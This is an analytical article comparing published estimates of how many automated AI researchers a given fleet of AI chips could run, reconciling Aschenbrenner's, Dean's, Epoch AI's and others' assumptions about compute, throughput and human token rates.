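AI developers rarely disclose how many chips they use, so Epoch AI infers the number from other evidence. The best evidence is for OpenAI, which disclosed that its data centres would use 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. An H100 draws about 1.45 kilowatts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment, so a gigawatt runs about 690,000 of them. A GB200 draws about 2.1 kilowatts but counts as 2.5 H100 equivalents (H100e), so a gigawatt of GB200s counts as about 1.2 million H100e.

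The conversion therefore depends on how many chips of each generation OpenAI has. Epoch AI assumes that each year's additions matched the mix Nvidia was selling slightly earlier. It also allows a 10% chance that the 1.9 gigawatts included cooling and other building overheads, in which case OpenAI had a little over 1 million H100e. An alternative calculation from OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud spending of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million H100e, close to the main estimate.

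The evidence for Anthropic is weaker. The estimate of its power capacity, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from a memo that its competitor OpenAI wrote for investors. That capacity is about three quarters of OpenAI's, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing in 2025. Anthropic may have added most of its chips late in the year, or paid less for them because it relies heavily on Amazon's cheaper Trainium chips.

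For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI starts with the roughly 5 million H100e that Google owned, assumes that 69% were running, and assigns 46% of those running chips to DeepMind. The 46% figure involves a lot of guesswork. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute served its cloud business, but that half includes business customers' use of DeepMind's own models. The estimate for Meta has a similar problem, because Meta uses perhaps half of its AI chips to recommend posts and advertisements.

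The worldwide total is based mainly on chipmakers' reported revenue, combined with estimated prices and the companies' statements about shipments. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90% intervals, most of which have an upper end about twice the lower end. It covers only the five largest chip designers and doesn't subtract retired chips, though retirements probably matter little because most of the stock is new.

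The widest of these intervals, Meta's, spans a factor of 2.7, much less than the factor of 33 between Epoch AI's lowest and highest human token rates.

### Tens of millions of A100s

Aschenbrenner's calculation requires 30 million A100-equivalents. Epoch AI counts an A100 as 0.32 H100e in its sales table, so the requirement is about 9.5 million H100e. The world's total stock of chips passed that number during 2025, two years ahead of the forecast.

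But Aschenbrenner was describing one company. OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, which equal only 5.5 million A100-equivalents. If its fleet quadruples in 2026, it will have about 22 million. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI internally forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12, and all the capacity added after 2025 holds GB200s, OpenAI would have about 14 million H100e, or 44 million A100-equivalents. Newer chips would raise the total further.

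OpenAI alone is therefore on course for Aschenbrenner's 30 million, provided it gets the power and money it expects. Reaching the top of the "tens of millions", 90 million A100-equivalents (28 million H100e), would be much harder, because OpenAI's computing power would have to quadruple in 2027 as well as in 2026.

Dean's 15 million H100e for the last quarter of 2027 equal 48 million A100-equivalents, somewhat more than Aschenbrenner needed. Dean thus expected a larger fleet but far fewer AI researchers. They disagreed about how much of the fleet would run researchers. Aschenbrenner assigned half the chips to researchers and half to experiments, leaving none for customers.

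### How companies divide their chips

Serving customers takes a large part of AI companies' computing power. Dean expected the leading company in 2025 to use 30% of its chips for customers, 40% for training runs, 20% for generating synthetic data (text that models write for training other models), 5% for experiments and only 3% for running AI research assistants. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between customers and research and development, which includes training. That left roughly 900,000 H100e for research and development at the end of the year. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for research and development and $2.7 billion for inference, so customers accounted for about 40% of the total.

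The division within research and development is less clear. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes from media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, rather than to customers or the final training runs of released models. Dean had guessed 4% for experiments that year. The categories differ, since a trial run of a new model could count as either training or an experiment, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Dean forecast that the share for experiments would rise to 35% by late 2027, but if it was already more than half in 2024, it would have to fall to reach that level.

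A company can quickly change how it divides its chips. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company restricted where researchers could run its Astra model for security reasons. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in one group of training and research workloads fell by 59%. Researchers moved other models onto about 85% of the freed chips. If AI researchers became worth more than experiments or extra training, a company could presumably reassign chips to them within weeks. Chips that serve customers would be harder to free, because the company would lose the revenue that pays for them.

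No company has published the share of its chips that runs AI for its own researchers, but OpenAI's figures allow a rough estimate. By mid-August 2026, the median member of its research organisation used more than $600 of inference a day at API prices, and the member at the 90th percentile more than $7,000, so the average was at least $940. If the organisation had 1,000 members, they used at least $940,000 a day, or 0.7% of the $137 million a day that OpenAI planned to spend on compute. The share would be higher if the organisation were larger, and lower if API prices were well above the cost of the chips.

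That 0.7% is below the 4% Dean expected for 2026, but Epoch AI estimates that the spending was doubling about once a month. Three doublings would bring it to about 5.5% and seven to nearly 90%, so the doubling has to slow down within months unless OpenAI takes chips from almost everything else.

The amount of agent labour was still small. OpenAI counted 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for each human workday. For 1,000 people, that equals about 1,000 agents running around the clock, while Dean expected 300,000 copies in early 2027.

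### The research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the company aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026, "running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs," and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028 (reproduced in Kellogg, *Bluesky Thread*, 2025). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025) applies the chip count to both systems, but Altman gave it only for the intern.

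On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the goal. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Among the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a human four to eight hours, more than half required people to intervene at least once. OpenAI expects the automated researcher it plans for 2028 to work more independently. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described a system that takes on larger research projects by itself, from forming hypotheses to running experiments and writing up the results.

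OpenAI did not say in its announcement how many chips the intern used. If its fleet was growing fourfold a year, it had about 4.5 million H100e by then. Three hundred thousand GB200s would be about 760,000 H100e, or 17% of that fleet. The estimate from researchers' spending is far lower, about 30,000 H100e for an organisation of 1,000 people. Altman may have counted the chips that run the intern's experiments, or OpenAI may have needed far fewer chips than he expected.

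The "intern" Altman described is a system that many researchers use at once, each with several agents, so his figure of hundreds of thousands of chips also isn't the number needed to run one intern. OpenAI has never said how many copies those chips were supposed to run.

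## The estimates on one scale

The table below shows each author's number of researchers divided by the number of chips that run them, if the researchers work around the clock. It leaves out chips used for training and experiments and keeps each author's human token rate. Throughput and human token rates are in tokens per second, and a dash marks a quantity the calculation doesn't use.

| Estimate | Chips (H100e) | Throughput per chip | Human token rate | Copies | Researcher-equivalents | Per H100e |
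|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2027 | 4.7 million | 29 | 1.7 | – | 83 million | 17.6 |
| Davidson, GPT-4 | 7,500 | 400 | 10 | 300,000 | 300,000 | 40 |
| Karnofsky, 2036 | 79 million | – | – | 317 million | 317 million | 4 |
| Amodei, 2027 | 1.1 million | – | – | 1 million | 10 to 100 million | 9 to 90 |
| Stewart Hunter and Taylor, chip method, 2030 | 102 million | 2.6 | 13.3 | 20 million | 20 million | 0.2 |
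| Dean, early 2027 | 400,000 | 172 | 13.3 | 300,000 | 5.2 million | 12.9 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 480,000 | 458 | 94 | – | 2.3 million | 4.9 |
| Brain yardstick, 2025 | 480,000 | – | – | 116,000 | 116,000 | 0.24 |
| Milkweed, end of 2024 | 4 million | – | – | – | 8 million | 2 |
| Bojie Li, 2026 | 3.6 million | 188 | 1 to 10 | 6.8 million | 68 to 680 million | 19 to 190 |
| Li and Bye, 2027 | 100 million | 20 to 103 | 94 | 33 to 171 million | 21 to 109 million | 0.2 to 1.1 |
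| Davidson's takeoff model, 2043 | 130 billion | – | – | 3 trillion | 3 trillion | 24 |

Some rows need extra assumptions. Amodei wrote of "millions" of copies, and the table uses one million. Bojie Li expected each copy to do as much coding and writing as 10 to 100 people, which implies that people work at 1 to 10 tokens a second. Counting each copy as one person would lower his ratio to 1.9.

Li and Bye gave a number of agents but no speed, so their row assumes 60 tokens a second and the human token rate implied by Epoch AI's 2025 median. At the pace of human thought, 8.3 tokens a second, the ratio would be 2.4 to 12. Their chip count is also inferred, based on a SemiAnalysis test in which each chip ran 48 DeepSeek agents. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* lists 57.5 agents per GB300 in a different benchmark. With that many agents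 per chip, the 1.9 billion DeepSeek agents would need 83 million H100e instead of 100 million.

Davidson's is the only takeoff model in the table because the others give no headcount to convert. Its ratio depends heavily on how much algorithms improve by 2043. Epoch AI notes that in GATE, the computing needed to run an AI worker can vary substantially between tasks.

The ratios span about three orders of magnitude, but four are much closer together: Aschenbrenner's 17.6, Davidson's 40 for GPT-4, Dean's 12.9 and Epoch AI's 4.9. Each is a central estimate for a model that existed or that its author expected by 2027. Each also has both a throughput and a human token rate, so readers can see where the estimates disagree.

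### The same working day

Three of these four authors counted researchers who work 24 hours a day, while Epoch AI counted people who work eight hours a day. The next table shows researcher-equivalents per H100e under each convention.

| Estimate | As published | Around the clock | Eight-hour days | 40-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 17.6 | 17.6 | 53 | 74 |
| Davidson, GPT-4 | 40 | 40 | 120 | 168 |
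| Dean | 12.9 | 12.9 | 39 | 54 |
| Epoch AI | 14.6 | 4.9 | 14.6 | 20 |
| Brain yardstick | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

As published, the four estimates range from 12.9 to 40, a factor of three. Much of that agreement comes from mixing the two conventions. If all the researchers work around the clock, the estimates range from 4.9 to 40, a factor of eight. Each is still within a factor of three of their geometric mean, 14.5.

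The convention matters more for headline numbers than for the ratios. Li and Bye calculated that 1.9 billion agents running nonstop would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time workers, roughly the world's population, so the same agents on the same chips can be reported as either number.

### From 300,000 to 100 million

Dean's 300,000 copies and Aschenbrenner's 100 million researchers differ by a factor of 333, or 2.5 orders of magnitude. The next table starts with Dean's figure and replaces one assumption at a time with Aschenbrenner's.

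| Change | Factor | Orders of magnitude | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean's copies | – | – | 300,000 |
| Count speed as well as copies | 17 | +1.24 | 5.2 million |
| Use Aschenbrenner's fleet (9.5 million H100e instead of 7 million) | 1.35 | +0.13 | 7.0 million |
| Give researchers half the chips instead of 6% | 8.7 | +0.94 | 61 million |
| Lower the throughput from 172 to 29 | 0.17 | −0.77 | 10.4 million |
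| Lower the human token rate from 13.3 to 1.7 | 8 | +0.90 | 83 million |
| Round up as Aschenbrenner did | 1.2 | +0.08 | 100 million |

The largest factor is whether the count includes speed, which accounts for about half of the gap between the estimates in orders of magnitude. This is a choice about what to count rather than a disagreement about AI.

The next largest is the research share, which depends on how well extra labour makes up for a shortage of experiments. Better hardware measurements wouldn't settle that.

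The human token rate has almost as large an effect. It is a claim about people, and neither author supported it with evidence about how many tokens a model has to generate to do a researcher's work.

Dean estimated fewer researchers than Aschenbrenner, but more than four times as many tokens from the company's chips. Dean's fleet of 7 million H100e would produce 1.2 billion tokens a second if all of it ran the model, while Aschenbrenner's larger fleet would produce 280 million.

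The gap also depends on which part of 2027 is compared. By the fourth quarter, Dean's forecast reaches about a fifth of Aschenbrenner's number, and the total in Dean's summary differs from that number by only a factor of two.

### The brain yardstick against the count of digital workers

Epoch AI's 7 million digital workers and its brain-based figure of about 100,000 differ by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

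| Change | Factor | Orders of magnitude | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain yardstick, as published | – | – | 100,000 |
| Undo the rounding | 1.16 | +0.06 | 116,000 |
| Replace the brain with GPT-5 at the pace of human thought | 228 | +2.36 | 26 million |
| Raise the human token rate from 8.3 to 94 | 0.09 | −1.05 | 2.3 million |
| Count eight-hour workers | 3 | +0.48 | 7 million |

Both numbers are based on the same fleet of 480,000 H100e and the same utilisation, which together give 10²⁵ useful operations a day. Apart from working hours and rounding, they differ only in the amount of arithmetic each worker needs.

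The factor of 228 assumes that GPT-5 does about 530 billion operations per token (10²⁵ operations divided by 19 trillion tokens). At Epoch AI's median, GPT-5 uses 11 times as many tokens as a person would think in the same time, which reduces the factor to about 20.

Uncertainty in the brain figure could account for most of this twentyfold gap. Using Byrnes's preferred 10¹⁴ operations a second instead of 10¹⁵ would raise the brain-based estimate from 0.24 to 2.4 workers per H100e, about half of Epoch AI's 4.9. The earlier conversion of Carlsmith's figure gave 0.4 rather than 0.24 because it assumed the higher utilisation typical of training.

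The gap might also shrink as models improve, because a model that could do a researcher's whole job might need far more computation per token than GPT-5.

### Offsetting assumptions

The four central ratios are within a factor of eight of each other, but their inputs vary more. Throughput ranges from 29 to 458 tokens a second, a factor of 16, and human token rates range from 1.7 to 94 tokens a second, a factor of 57. The ratios vary less because the estimate with the lowest throughput also has the lowest human token rate, and the estimate with the highest throughput has the highest.

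The next table combines each throughput with every human token rate to show how much the results depend on the choice of rate. The combinations used in the published estimates are on the diagonal.

| Throughput per H100e | Aschenbrenner's rate (1.7) | Davidson's rate (10) | Dean's rate (13.3) | Epoch AI's rate (94) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 29 | 17.6 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| Davidson, 400 | 240 | 40 | 30 | 4.2 |
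| Dean, 172 | 103 | 17 | 12.9 | 1.8 |
| Epoch AI, 458 | 275 | 46 | 34 | 4.9 |

The full table runs from 0.3 to 275 researchers per H100e, almost three orders of magnitude. There are 24 ways to pair each throughput with a different human token rate. In 18 of them, the highest ratio is at least 35 times the lowest. Only two of the 24 give a narrower spread than the published combination.

Part of the offset may have a real cause. A small model uses little compute per token but may need more tokens to solve a problem, so high throughput and a high token rate can occur together. GPT-5 fits this description, since Epoch AI guessed that it had at most 300 billion active parameters and measured its token use on actual tasks.

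Aschenbrenner's two inputs, a token price and the pace of internal monologue, have no similar link. If he had used Dean's rate for human thought, his ratio would have been 2.2 instead of 17.6 with the same chips and model.

The evidence for throughput is better than the evidence for the human token rate, and it suggests that Aschenbrenner's throughput was too low. About a factor of three of his gap with Epoch AI comes from the token price. GPT-5's output cost $10 per million tokens, compared with $30 for GPT-4 Turbo's. Putting the lower price into his formula gives 88 tokens a second per H100e, which is still a factor of five below Epoch AI's figure.

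Revenue can explain the rest. Nineteen trillion tokens a day at $10 per million would bring in $69 billion a year, but Dean projected OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $14 billion. If both figures are roughly right, OpenAI earned only about $2 per million tokens on average. That is plausible for a company that gives many tokens away and sells others by subscription, and it means list prices are a poor guide to how much its chips produce.

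Dean also estimated OpenAI's throughput in 2024, using Sam Altman's statement that the company generated 100 billion words a day in February of that year. After allowing for growth, Dean estimated that 75,000 H100s were processing about 2 trillion tokens a day, half of them output. That works out to 154 output tokens a second per chip, close to the 172 in the 2027 forecast. The two figures share an author, so they are not independent, but the 2024 figure is at least partly based on observed use.

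The agreement on researchers per chip is weak confirmation for two other reasons. Aschenbrenner, Davidson and Dean all started from some version of GPT-4, so an atypical feature of that model family would affect all three estimates. Davidson's figure of 40 is for GPT-4 itself, and comparing it with forecasts for 2027 hides how far his ratio falls for larger models.

Estimates for 2027 alone differ much more. Stewart Hunter and Taylor's projections for that year imply 0.4 workers per H100e with the brain method and 114 with flat running costs. Amodei's essay implies 9 to 90, and the Li and Bye row gives 0.2 to 1.1. Together they span 2.7 orders of magnitude, and Aschenbrenner and Dean fall in the upper half of that range.

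### What an H100e leaves out

Chips differ widely in how many agents they run per H100e, the common unit. *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes a benchmark that replays real coding-agent sessions. On that benchmark, Wccftech lists 57.5 agents per chip for the GB300 and 1.4 for the H200. Per H100e, the GB300 runs 16 times as many agents as the H200.

NVIDIA reports a large lead for the GB300 at both 20 and 60 tokens a second per agent. If the counts per chip are for 20 tokens a second, the GB300 produces 460 tokens a second per H100e and the H200 produces 28. These happen to be almost exactly the throughputs in the Epoch AI and Aschenbrenner estimates. Changing only the hardware, with the same model and workload, can therefore shift throughput across the whole range of the four estimates.

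The older chip is at a particular disadvantage here because the benchmark's model takes up most of the memory in a server of eight H200s. A smaller model would narrow the gap between the chips.

The average chip improves more slowly than this comparison suggests. Li's index implies a 1.8-fold annual gain per H100e. At that rate, two more years would raise Epoch AI's 2025 ratio from 4.9 to about 15, between Dean's 12.9 and Aschenbrenner's 17.6. This adjustment is reasonable for hardware, but it assumes that a 2027 model needs no more memory or arithmetic per token than GPT-5.

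The length of the texts can affect the estimate as much as the type of chip. At 94 tokens a second per researcher, the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips in Epoch AI's Kimi K2.6 exercise could do the work of 212 million people if the texts are short, but only 5.3 million if they are very long.

### How many chips a research staff needs

Inverting the ratios gives the hardware needed for a research staff of a given size. The table includes both ends of Epoch AI's 90% interval, 400,000 to 300 million eight-hour workers. All researchers in the table work around the clock.

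| Estimate | 1,000 researchers | 10,000 researchers | 100,000 researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, high end | 5 | 48 | 480 |
| Davidson, GPT-4 | 25 | 250 | 2,500 |
| Davidson's takeoff model, 2043 | 42 | 420 | 4,200 |
| Aschenbrenner | 57 | 570 | 5,700 |
| Dean | 77 | 770 | 7,700 |
| Epoch AI, median | 210 | 2,100 | 21,000 |
| Li and Bye | 920 to 4,800 | 9,200 to 48,000 | 92,000 to 480,000 |
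| Epoch AI, low end | 3,600 | 36,000 | 360,000 |
| Brain yardstick | 4,100 | 41,000 | 410,000 |

All figures are in H100e. For staff who work eight hours a day, divide them by three.

The leading AI companies together employed about 10,000 people in 2025. Under the four central estimates, matching that many people around the clock would take between 250 and 2,100 H100e. That is at most about 0.1% of the 1.74 million H100e that OpenAI was using at the end of the year. Even at the low end of Epoch AI's interval, it would take 2% of OpenAI's total.

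A staff of 100,000 would need 1.2% of OpenAI's chips at Epoch AI's median estimate, 21% at the low end and 24% under the brain yardstick. The industry could supply that many chips quickly. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped Google TPUs equivalent to about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone. But under the AI Futures Project's penalty for parallel work, 100 times as many researchers do only 10 times as much work.

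Chip costs look low for every estimate in the table. If an H100e rents for $2 an hour, an hour of a researcher's work costs 11 cents by Aschenbrenner's ratio, 41 cents at Epoch AI's median and about $8 by the brain yardstick. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 does an hour's worth of software work for $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for a human engineer. These comparisons cover only work that the AI can complete, and they exclude the cost of experiments and of people to check the results.

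In Dean's guess about everyday use in 2024, the ratio is much worse. Dean assumed that OpenAI gave 1,000 employees 1,000 H100s to use, running a model with the equivalent of 2 trillion parameters. Each employee would get about 800,000 tokens a day, but only 16 minutes of visible output, because the model wrote eight tokens of reasoning for every token it showed. Each chip averaged about 8 tokens a second, so it supported 0.6 of a researcher at Dean's human token rate. The forecast for early 2027 is 20 times as high per H100e, with a model five times as large. It depends on faster memory, large batches and chips that are busy all day.

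### The smallest possible staff

The low figures for 1,000 researchers don't account for the minimum number of chips needed to hold even one copy of the model in memory. Dean's model of 10 trillion parameters takes up 5 terabytes at 4-bit precision. The next table shows how many chips of each type are needed to hold it, without counting the memory for the text it is processing.

| Chip | Memory per chip | Chips needed | H100e |
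|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 gigabytes | 63 | 63 |
| H200 | 141 gigabytes | 36 | 36 |
| B200 | 192 gigabytes | 27 | 68 |
| GB300 | 288 gigabytes | 18 | 45 |
| Dean's imagined 2027 chip | 17.8 terabytes | 1 | 100 |

Smaller models can fit on fewer chips. DeepSeek V4 Pro needs 800 gigabytes of memory, which ten H100s or three GB300s could provide. Epoch AI's high-end figure of 5 H100e for 1,000 researchers would therefore be impossible with that model on H100s, whatever the model's throughput.

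A company that buys only the minimum also gets very little work from each chip. Eight standard servers hold 64 H100s with 5.12 terabytes of memory. Loading Dean's model leaves 120 gigabytes, enough for four texts of 20,000 tokens. The chips read 214 terabytes a second and each step reads 5.1 terabytes, so they add about 42 tokens a second to each text if communication between chips takes no time. That is the output of 13 researchers, or 0.2 per H100e instead of 12.9, because the chips reread the whole model at each step to serve just four texts.

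The imagined 2027 chip has enough memory to avoid this, but a small staff still can't run at both the forecast speed and the forecast efficiency. One chip could run 440 slow copies, equal to about 1,500 researchers. Two chips could run 50 copies at the forecast speed of 230 tokens a second, equal to about 860 researchers. A staff of 1,000 at that speed would therefore need three chips, or 300 H100e, rather than the 77 in the table. The minimum no longer matters by 10,000 researchers, because eight chips in two groups of four could run 600 copies at the forecast speed, equal to about 10,350 researchers.
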